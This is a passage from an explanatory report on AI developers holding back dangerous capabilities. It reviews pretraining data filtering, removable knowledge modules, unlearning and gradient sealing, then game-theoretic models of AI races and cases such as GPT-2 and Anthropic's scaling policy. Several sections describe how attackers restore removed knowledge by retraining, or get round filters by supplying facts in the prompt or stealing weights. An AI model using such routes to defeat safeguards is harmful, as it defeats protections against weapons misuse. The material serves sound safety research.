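This section has so far treated the expected harm as known, but developers usually have to guess it. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) models a new technology that speeds up economic growth but might turn out to cause a disaster. Society learns about the danger over time, and if a disaster happens, some industries that have adopted the technology can't go back to the old one.

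The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology gradually. Waiting postpones some benefits, but adopting too early can cause irreversible damage. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster growth can justify slower adoption, because there is more to lose. Companies that don't pay for all the damage they cause adopt too quickly.

The model supports a delay only if people learn something useful in the meantime. Developers can test an AI system without selling it, but some dangers appear only when many people use it. A developer that waits alone can't stop its rivals from going ahead. It may learn from their accidents, but only after the harm has happened.

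## Never training a capability compared with withholding it at release

The developer in the earlier examples built a capability and then decided not to sell it. It could instead have kept its model from learning the capability. That protects better against theft and against the developer later changing its mind, but it also means the developer can't sell the capability even to customers it trusts.

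### Where a developer can hold back

Most safeguards come after training. A developer can teach the finished model to refuse dangerous requests, put classifiers in front of it or keep it off the market. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable 5 with classifiers and offers Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations.

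A developer can keep a capability out of a model by filtering dangerous text from the training data, skipping the practice tasks that would sharpen the skill, or confining the knowledge to one part of the network and deleting that part before release. These methods are closer to inherently safer design than refusals and classifiers, which are add-on safeguards.

Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a trained model, a technique called unlearning. A few hundred steps of further training, and often far fewer, usually restore the knowledge.

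### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents related to biological weapons. Their strict filter removed every document with at least two suspicious terms, such as "pathogen", or more than 8% of the total. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase of training and let the harmless ones back in.

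The filtered models did no better than guessing on dangerous biology when they had to judge each possible answer separately. On an ordinary multiple-choice test, filtering lowered scores less than circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous topics. But circuit breaking quickly failed when the researchers retrained the model on harmless Wikipedia text, and filtering didn't. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out.

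That attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour. An attacker could easily afford a longer run. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle is finding good training text, because the research dataset they used, including its test questions, had cost more than $200,000 to make. That price would stop an amateur but probably not a government.

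In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its own models' training data. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Filtering therefore removed a third of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing, but that margin was only 8.7 percentage points.

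The classifier that best recognised AI-written harmful documents was too expensive to run on all the training text. When the researchers used it to double-check documents flagged by a cheaper classifier, a model trained on the filtered text scored slightly higher on harmful knowledge than one trained with no filter.

Dangerous facts often appear in mostly harmless documents, so Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about 1/30.

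Rathi and Radford found that filtering a subject out of a model's training data can make the model better at refusing questions about it. After the same refusal training, a model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, and it didn't refuse noticeably more of the other questions. This is evidence against the objection that a model has to understand a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. The filtered model was worse at telling one medical field from another, but it could apparently tell familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones, which is enough for a refusal.

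### Knowledge in removable parts

A developer that filters its training data has to train two models if it wants one version for the public and another for virologists. Several research groups have tried to get both versions from a single training run.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer's parameters for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved parameters. Some articles labelled as non-biology were used to train the model with those parameters switched off, so that it learned to work without them. Setting the reserved parameters to zero after training removed most of the model's knowledge of biology.

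This method also copes with labelling mistakes. In a test with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge, the training data included 144 million unlabelled tokens of Spanish. The network outside the reserved part learned only as much from them as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes that part too.

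In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects. They gave a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The developer can switch each module on or off, which gives 16 possible versions. One training run matched five separately filtered models while using a fifth of their computing power.

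When half the training text had no labels, the modular model predicted text on its switched-off subjects about as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. A model trained on filtered text did about as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through. Much of what a small model learns from a virology paper is ordinary English, so the 60% figure makes the removal look worse than it was. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models got larger.

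| Study | Harmful ability lost | Useful ability lost | Extra computing power | Resistance to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Fell to guessing on the harder test | None found in unrelated subjects | Less than 1% | Held for 305 million tokens |
| Chen and colleagues | A third of the score above guessing | No significant loss | Not reported | Not tested |
| Rathi and Radford | Fell to about guessing on two medical exams | Slight loss in biology | A small fraction of training | 13 times as much text as after unlearning |
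| Shilov and colleagues | More than filtering removed | Slight loss in general knowledge | 5–6% | 92 million tokens, against 13 million after unlearning |
| Roland and colleagues | About as much as with filtering | Small loss in general text | None in training, slightly more in use | Similar to filtering, against a weak attack |

The attacks in the last column are very different. Roland and colleagues retrained their models on only about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used. All the models were far smaller than commercial ones, and most of the experiments removed a harmless substitute for the dangerous knowledge. Filtering worked better as models grew, up to 5 billion parameters, which is encouraging. But a frontier model might work out missing facts from neighbouring sciences, and experiments on small models can't show whether it would.

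Developers would also like to remove knowledge from models they have already trained. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move hazardous biology knowledge into new "experts", sections of the network that process only some of the text, and then delete them. Deleting the experts left 30.5 to 36.6 points of the model's score on hazardous biology in the rest of the network, and a separate clean-up step had to remove what remained. Confining knowledge seems much easier while the model is learning it.

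*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) tries to stop a released model from learning a forbidden ability later. Training adjusts a parameter in proportion to a gradient. For the parameters of certain gates in the network, that gradient is

c × φ′(u) × h

where h is the signal entering the gate, u is that signal after weighting, φ′(u) is the slope of the gate's response curve and c stands for the influence of the rest of the network. The method finds gates that matter for learning the forbidden ability and pushes u far below zero, where the slope is almost flat. Later training then hardly changes those gates. Someone who has the weights could presumably reset the gates by hand, so this may slow down an attacker who uses ordinary training more than one who understands the defence.

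### Where removal fails

A model doesn't need to have learned a fact that the user can supply. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Their models trained on filtered data answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented the models from doing so, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who retrained the model and also supplied the abstract.

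This weakness matters more as AI agents search the web. It is less serious when the dangerous information is easy to find, since an attacker could read it without the model's help. A developer can also take advantage of it by filtering the training data and giving only trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge.

Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, their models were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model can be rude or obey a harmful request without any special knowledge.

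Cybersecurity is a harder case than biology because an attacker can paste a program's code into the prompt, and because finding flaws in that code depends largely on general coding skill. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, sees skill in cyberattacks as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy.

Anthropic has nevertheless tried to limit cyber capabilities in models for general sale. ITPro quotes the company saying it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" these capabilities while training Claude Opus 4.7, its first release after Project Glasswing. Opus 4.7 still scored 80.6% on one test of reasoning about documents, up from 57.1% for the previous version, according to The Decoder. But we can't tell from that comparison whether the reduction weakened other abilities, because Anthropic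 hasn't published results for an Opus 4.7 trained without it.

Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it deliberately avoided training the model, released in July 2026, on cyber tasks. Opus 5 became much better at them anyway. In Anthropic's own test, reported by Quartz (2026), Opus 5 found flaws 79.4% of the time and Mythos 5 found them 80% of the time. Opus 5 wrote working exploits for only 4 of the challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

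So leaving out the training barely limited the model's ability to find flaws, but may have limited its ability to exploit them. Opus 5 came close to Fable 5 in general ability, and Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so general intelligence probably doesn't explain the whole gap in exploits. Some of the gap may come from Opus 5 being worse at long tasks. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, notes that in two other tests Opus 5 stayed close to Mythos 5 when given two hours but fell behind when given six. If so, the gap may close as general models get better at long tasks.

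The partial reduction had commercial value because a smaller hazard needed less protection. Anthropic expected its cyber classifiers to interrupt Opus 5 about 85% less often than Fable 5, and it let ordinary customers search source code for flaws. The company still blocked requests to write exploits or test a network by breaking into it.

### What the developer gives up

| | Filter the training data | Confine the knowledge to a removable part | Train the ability, then block it |
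|---|---|---|---|
| When the cost falls | Before training, and then as lost sales | During training, and then as lost sales to the public | After training, as lost sales, filters and security |
| Can the developer reverse it? | Only by more training | Immediately, if it kept the part | Immediately |
| Can it still use or sell the ability? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What a thief obtains | A model without the ability | Everything, if the thief copies the part too | Everything |
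| What a downloader of open weights obtains | A model without the ability | A model without the ability, if the developer deleted the part | Everything, once the downloader has trained away the refusals |
| Temptation to release when a rival moves | Weaker, because of the delay | Strong | Strong |

Filtering binds a developer most firmly but also forfeits the most revenue. A developer that blocks an ability it has already trained can still use it to protect its own systems and sell it to vetted customers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, for instance, invites security teams to apply for advanced cyber capabilities on several models, including Opus 5.5. Removable parts preserve that income too, but because the developer keeps the ability, they do little to stop it from changing its mind.

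The developer also has to filter training data before it can test the model, when it knows least about the danger and the lost sales. Blocking a capability at release is easier to undo, so the developer can start cautiously and adjust after more testing. In 2025, Anthropic put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model was dangerous enough to require them, and said it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

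A developer that withholds a capability at release has to guard it for as long as the model exists, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters on the developer's computers. Anthropic's protections for Opus 4 included limits on the data leaving its systems, to stop anyone from copying out the whole model (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*).

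For the same reason, a company that publishes its weights has much more to gain from filtering. It can't put a classifier in front of copies on other people's machines, and it can't charge much for vetted access to something that anyone can download. Roland and colleagues suggest that their method could also let a company publish a version with the dangerous module deleted and sell access to the full one. They warn that building the method into a commercial model would take a lot of work, and they don't know whether the module would stay separate through later training.

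### How firmly filtering binds

A developer that filters its data can still undo the decision, and it has the missing text and plenty of computing power, which most attackers lack. The experiment by Shilov and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much training this takes. Their strictly filtered model caught up on biology after training on 92 million tokens of biology text mixed with an equal amount of other text. The combined 184 million tokens are about 5% of the 3.7 billion in the original training run.

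Restoring filtered-out knowledge to a frontier model could take more retraining than estimated. A model that catches up at predicting biology text isn't necessarily as useful in a laboratory as an unfiltered one, and Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that knowledge added after the main training may work less well. However, Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed proportionally less retraining to recover what filtering had removed.

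The earlier developer's capability would earn $100 million a month, and its rivals are four months behind. If the developer had filtered the capability out of training, restoring it might take two months and cost $50 million, or 5% of a $1 billion training run. A developer that changed its mind on the first day could then sell the capability for the last two months of its lead and make $150 million after paying to restore it. If it had only blocked the capability, it could start selling immediately and make $400 million. After about six weeks, the developer that filtered could no longer earn back the cost of restoring the capability before its rivals caught up, so it would have no reason to break its restraint early.

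Suppose that after the rival's release, each further month without the capability costs the developer $100 million in lost business from existing customers. The developer will then pay the $50 million, because waiting one more month would cost twice as much.

In the earlier example, restraint cost this developer $700 million. Filtering raises that to $950 million by adding $50 million for the training and $200 million for the two months the training takes. If the developer had instead trained the capability and blocked it, it could have released it on the same day as the rival. Selling it to vetted customers at a profit of $30 million a month would also have reduced the original cost to $580 million. Lower spending on filters and security would narrow the $370 million difference between the two approaches, but filtering would still delay the developer's response to its rival by two months.

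## What models of competition predict for a developer that holds back

The examples so far assumed that rivals catch up on a fixed date whatever the developer does, but real companies watch each other and react. Game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help predict whether a rival will copy a developer that holds back or take its customers. In most models, a company holds back alone only if it fears a disaster that would hurt it too, or expects others to follow.

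### Two firms and one dangerous capability

Suppose two firms can each release a dangerous capability or hold it back. The table shows their profits, which are invented.

| | Firm B releases | Firm B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A releases** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 12, B gets 3 |
| **Firm A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 12 | A gets 7, B gets 7 |

If firm B releases, firm A makes 10 by releasing and 3 by holding back. If B holds back, A makes 12 by releasing and 7 by holding back. Releasing is better for A either way. B faces the same choice, so both release. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither firm could do better by changing only its own choice.

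In this example, the firms make 10 each by releasing and would make only 7 each by holding back, so on profits alone they have no reason to want an agreement to hold back. That differs from a prisoner's dilemma, to which AI competition is often compared, where each player's best choice leaves both worse off. If each release did 4 units of harm to other people, the total for everyone would be 14 if both firms held back and 12 if both released, but both would still release because their own profits wouldn't change.

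Now suppose that each release also costs both firms *h*, perhaps because a disaster would ruin the whole industry.

| *h* | Both release | Both hold back | Release alone | Hold back alone | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 12 | 3 | Both release and are better off for it |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 1 | Both release, though both would prefer mutual restraint |
| 6 | −2 | 7 | 6 | −3 | Each does what it expects the other to do |
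| 8 | −6 | 7 | 4 | −5 | Each holds back whatever the other does |

The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when *h* passes 1.5 and a stag hunt when *h* passes 5. In a stag hunt, a firm wants to hold back if its rival does, but not otherwise. When *h* is above 7, a firm holds back even if its rival releases.

That last result assumes that a second release adds to the danger. If one release is enough to cause all the harm, A can't prevent any of it once B has released. A then gets 10 − *h* by releasing and 3 − *h* by holding back, so it releases however large *h* is.

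### Racing to the precipice

Firms also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

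A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A larger μ means skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

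s = μ / (en)

or complete safety if this exceeds 1.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the most capable team wins with a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team. If the leading team chose a higher safety level, the second team could gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake it.

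These formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity, more teams and more information usually make the race more dangerous. But when skill matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability, extra teams can make the race safer, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win. At μ = 10 and full enmity, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%.

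The result on information depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also covers races in which a small lead only improves a team's odds. According to Emery-Xu's summary, teams that learn each other's capabilities may find they are far apart and compete less, or find they are close and cut safety drastically. On balance, public information was safer than private information unless small leads were highly decisive.

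The leading AI companies are close in ability and can test each other's public models, so the public-information case is probably the most relevant. With full enmity and a lead of 0.1, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. That is surely too pessimistic, because real companies don't compete in a single race for everything. But the model also makes an optimistic assumption, noted in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), that a disaster hurts every firm equally. A company that expected outsiders to bear most of the harm would have even less reason to be careful.

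### When safety becomes cheaper

Safety methods that require giving up less capability should make restraint easier, but companies can use the gain to move faster. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model of this trade-off built by Robert Trager and four colleagues. Suppose a company accepts a 10% chance of disaster, and a breakthrough halves the danger at every level of capability. The risk falls to 5% if the company builds the same system as before, but may return to 10% if it builds a more capable one. This is called risk compensation, and competition makes it worse because rivals can use the same breakthrough to get ahead.

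The safety breakthrough does reduce risk if companies are already so close to the limit of what they can build that more capability would be prohibitively expensive. Small safety improvements may therefore help most when companies are careless and already pushing as hard as they can, because more careful companies still have room to increase capability.

*Notes on risk compensation* suggests that human feedback training may have had this effect by making companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. That is plausible, but nobody knows what they would have released without that training.

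### When regulation helps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when a rule against unsafe development would leave the competitors better off. In its model, 100 virtual companies race in pairs and tend to copy strategies that earn more. An unsafe company works *s* times as fast as a safe one, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback and loses everything.

Suppose the race is short and the final prize is enormous. Two safe companies share the prize. Two unsafe companies also share it, but earn it *s* times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − *p*. The group therefore does better with safety when *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or

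p > 1 − 1/s

However, an unsafe company also beats a safe one to the whole prize. Against one opponent of each kind, a safe company wins half a prize in total and an unsafe company wins one and a half. Safety spreads through the population only when 1.5*s*(1 − *p*) is less than 0.5, or

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe companies are 1.5 times as fast, the risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between those levels, companies choose unsafe development even though they would all do better with safe development, so regulation helps. Above 78%, they choose safe development without regulation. Below 33%, regulation would only delay the benefits. Han and colleagues count only the companies' payoffs, so unsafe development could still be bad for society below 33% if the public also suffered.

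In a very long race, the income from each step matters more than the final prize, and safe strategies usually win. One such strategy starts safe and then copies the opponent's last move. When unsafe work is hard to detect, this strategy does better against unsafe companies than always staying safe does.

People behaved somewhat like this in the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Players responded to their opponent's last move, and those who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which had language models play a race game of this kind, describes the rules. A safe move advances a player by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds, then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. Unsafe moves raise a player's chance of losing everything at the end.

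### How much one company can achieve

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much risk one lab's restraint would remove. In its model, three AI labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, but a lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

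A lab accepts another month of delay only if each month lowers the cumulative hazard, a measure of the total danger, by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's figures (*N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5), the threshold is about 8.3% a month. If the three labs decided together, it would be 0.25%, because a delay that applied to all of them wouldn't change anyone's odds.

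| | Research share of the lab that slows | Research share of its rivals | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| One lab slows moderately | 10% | 46% | 68% |
| One lab slows to the jointly chosen pace | 0.06% | 35% | 57% |
| All three slow to that pace | 0.06% | 0.06% | 6% |

A lab that slows all the way on its own achieves 27% of the reduction in risk that a common rule would. By Gan's formulas, its chance of the prize falls from a third to about 1%, and its expected payoff falls by about a fifth. A lab that holds back moderately, cutting its research share to 10%, loses only about 2% of its expected payoff, because a better chance of survival nearly makes up for worse odds of winning. This result depends on a 75% chance of catastrophe, which Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the danger were much smaller,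 the lab would gain less from reducing it.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at a wide range of tasks. In their model, when there are enough competitors, companies keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI has become negative. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it was still in the race, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that companies afraid of coming second may race no matter how large the catastrophe would be.

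### Restraint that depends on the rival

The most hopeful recent results come from models in which firms see what their rivals do and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' maximum speed. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

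A firm's profits grow at rate α when it develops at full speed, and shrink at rate β when its rival does. If both firms race instead of developing at a safe pace, which is a fraction *g* of full speed, each firm's growth rises by (1 − *g*)(α − β). The firms won't keep to the safe pace if the yearly rate of disaster is below this figure. Against a rival that always races, a firm gains (1 − *g*)α in growth by racing too, because it avoids falling behind. If the yearly rate of disaster is above (1 − *g*)α, all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium.

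Suppose α is 40% a year, β is 20% and *g* is one half. The firms race if the disaster rate is below 10% a year, and a safe pace can last if the rate is above 20%. Between 10% and 20%, both racing and restraint are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. In that range, a leader may pause and let its rival catch up if it expects the rival to slow down afterwards. If it expects the rival to keep racing, pausing only wastes its lead.

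In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh examined firms that cannot resume racing once they stop. If each firm knows the other is rational and sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where the danger outweighs the extra profit. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster strikes. Detecting a rival's stop faster doesn't always help, because it can tempt a firm to wait for its rival to stop first.

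In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement. In a stag hunt, a company would mainly need to know that its rivals would stop. Amodei's wish for enforcement suggests he thinks somebody would gain by cheating, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

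### When lone restraint is rational

A large lead gives a developer time to be careful and still finish first. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, doubling the lead doubles the winner's safety level, up to complete safety. A lead helps a developer less if it never intends to release the capability, since in the profit table it still gives up 5 when its rival has nothing to sell. A lead is safest when the rival is weak. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a laggard that isn't very capable won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But a leader shouldn't assume its rival will wait, because players who fell behind in the experiment took more risks.

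Restraint can also benefit a developer if rivals copy it. Suppose *h* is 2 and B will do whatever A does. A gets 7 if both hold back and 6 if both release, so it holds back. Without the shared harm, A would get 10 if both released, so it would release. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict that rivals will slow down if a company can convincingly commit to caution. In Gan's model with *N* labs, if one lab slows slightly, the others slow too only when the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab would keep without winning. Otherwise they speed up. The condition always holds with two labs, but the prize must be more than 3 times as large with three labs and more than 15 times as large with five.

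Rivals that meet repeatedly can punish each other. Suppose *h* is 2 and each firm threatens to release in every later round if the other breaks its restraint. A firm that cheats gets 10 once and 6 a round afterwards, while one that holds back gets 7 every round. Holding back is better if the firm values next round's profit at 75% or more of this round's. If its rival takes two rounds to notice the cheating, that threshold rises to about 87%. Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that secret progress inside a company makes restraint harder to sustain when the danger is moderate. The threat fails if one round of cheating can win the market for good. It also fails if there is no shared harm, because both firms would rather release and get 10 than hold back and get 7.

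Fear of a shared disaster can be enough to make a firm hold back, even without any punishment. When *h* is 6, a firm should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. When *h* is 8, it should hold back whatever it expects its rival to do, provided that each release adds to the danger.

Customers could also make holding back alone profitable by rewarding caution. In the profit table, a firm that held back while its rival released would have to earn an extra 7 from them to close the gap with releasing, which would more than triple its profit. An expected penalty of 7 for releasing would close the same gap. There is little evidence that customers pay nearly that much extra for a product because it lacks a capability.

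### Is it really a race?

Some critics think companies race partly because they misunderstand the game. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) identify five conditions that help developers cooperate. One is trust, and the other four correspond to numbers in the profit table: a large benefit when both hold back (7), a low payoff when both release (10), a small loss from holding back alone (3) and a small gain from releasing alone (12). They argue that people exaggerate how far developers' interests conflict and pay too much attention to relative gains. If so, correcting these beliefs could make cooperation easier.

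*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so the belief that a race exists can help create one. It concludes that racing isn't in the racer's interest, since the risks are high and the benefits of winning may be smaller than people assume.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a blog post by a philosophy teacher, makes the case with a simple formula. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the size of the loss in a disaster and *p* the probability that the winner's AI causes one. If nobody builds, both sides get 0. A side that builds alone expects (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, so it would rather not build if the other side also refrains and

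p > W / (W + D)

If a disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk of it is enough to cancel the expected gain from winning, and if it is 99 times as bad, a 1% risk is enough.

The post quotes two opponents. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that a few months' lag could leave a country permanently behind, so any agreement would be unstable. Hunter Ash points out that a country can keep nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but can't build an AI in retaliation once its rival's AI has taken control. He thinks deterrence would need a probability of disaster "well north of 50%". By the formula, the threshold is that high only for someone who thinks winning would be at least as good as a disaster would be bad. A reader of the post suggested that some leaders might think so if they hoped AI would save them from ageing and death.

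Above the threshold, each side still wants to build if it expects the other to. Aschenbrenner and Ash are therefore right that a country can't safely stop on trust alone, but this shows that countries need a way to verify each other's restraint, not that everyone must race.

The critics' argument is strongest when the danger is high enough for both racing and restraint to be equilibria, because the outcome then depends on what each firm expects the other to do. It is much weaker when *h* is 2 or less, since a firm would release even if it were certain its rival would hold back. Many dangerous capabilities probably fall in this range. If criminals use a model to break into hospitals, the hospitals and their patients suffer most of the harm, and AI companies can go on selling the model.

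## What happened when AI developers held back alone

AI developers have several times withheld a model, or stopped training one, without any assurance that rivals would do the same. Most of these episodes lasted weeks or months, and some ended soon after a rival released a similar model. In recent cases the developers usually kept using the withheld models themselves, so holding back reduced their sales more often than it slowed their progress.

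### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt for several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI feared people would use it to write fake news and spam, so it withheld the full model and published a version less than a tenth of the size. It released the full model nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young computer scientists from Brown University, had trained and published their own copy using about $50,000 of computing power. OpenAI lost little by delaying because it had no product to sell.

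Google described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and a successor, LaMDA, in 2021, but offered the public only limited demonstrations. It worried that the chatbots would give false and offensive answers, which could also have damaged its search business, so its caution was partly commercial. Two of the chatbots' main developers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left in 2021 to found Character.AI, a chatbot company.

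OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to users less than four months later. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its co-founder Noam Shazeer.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. Once ChatGPT was public, withholding a similar model no longer protected anyone, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. By then, OpenAI already had the best-known chatbot in the world.

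### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a much more explicit promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy set out safeguards for each level of dangerous ability. Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models became more dangerous faster than it could build the safeguards.

This promise did not depend on what competitors did, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. By 2025, before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic had added a broader exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its models would then add little to the overall risk. It would have to acknowledge that risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic never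 announced that it had paused a training run to keep the promise.

Version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, made restraint depend on Anthropic's position relative to competitors. If Anthropic has a significant lead and the risk of catastrophe is serious, it will delay a model, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" (Axios, quoted in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*). If competitors have strong safety measures, Anthropic plans at least to match them, but Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it need not wait if it makes a considerable effort and fails. If competitors are close behind and careless, Anthropic doesn't promise to stop.

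Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one developer, while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "could result in a world that is less safe". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also said that it often could not tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that it could not reach some of the highest security standards without government help. It replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

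Mowshowitz objects that the new policy has no test that a model must pass before Anthropic can release it. He reads the policy as a decision to keep pace with competitors even when a release would be unsafe, and notes that Anthropic could change its mind again about its remaining commitments. Under the old policy, a dangerous new ability could trigger a halt. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told *TIME* that without this trigger, the danger might rise gradually without prompting a warning.

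Anthropic's argument is strongest for misuse, because attackers can move to another model. It is weaker for accidents during training or internal use. If Anthropic's next model would be dangerous to train, Anthropic can avoid that danger by not training it, whatever OpenAI does, although OpenAI's next model may be just as dangerous.

The condition that Anthropic have a significant lead may also rarely be met. Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is significant, and the leading companies are usually close together. A company in a tight race could conclude every time that it was not far enough ahead to stop.

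### What rivals' policies allow

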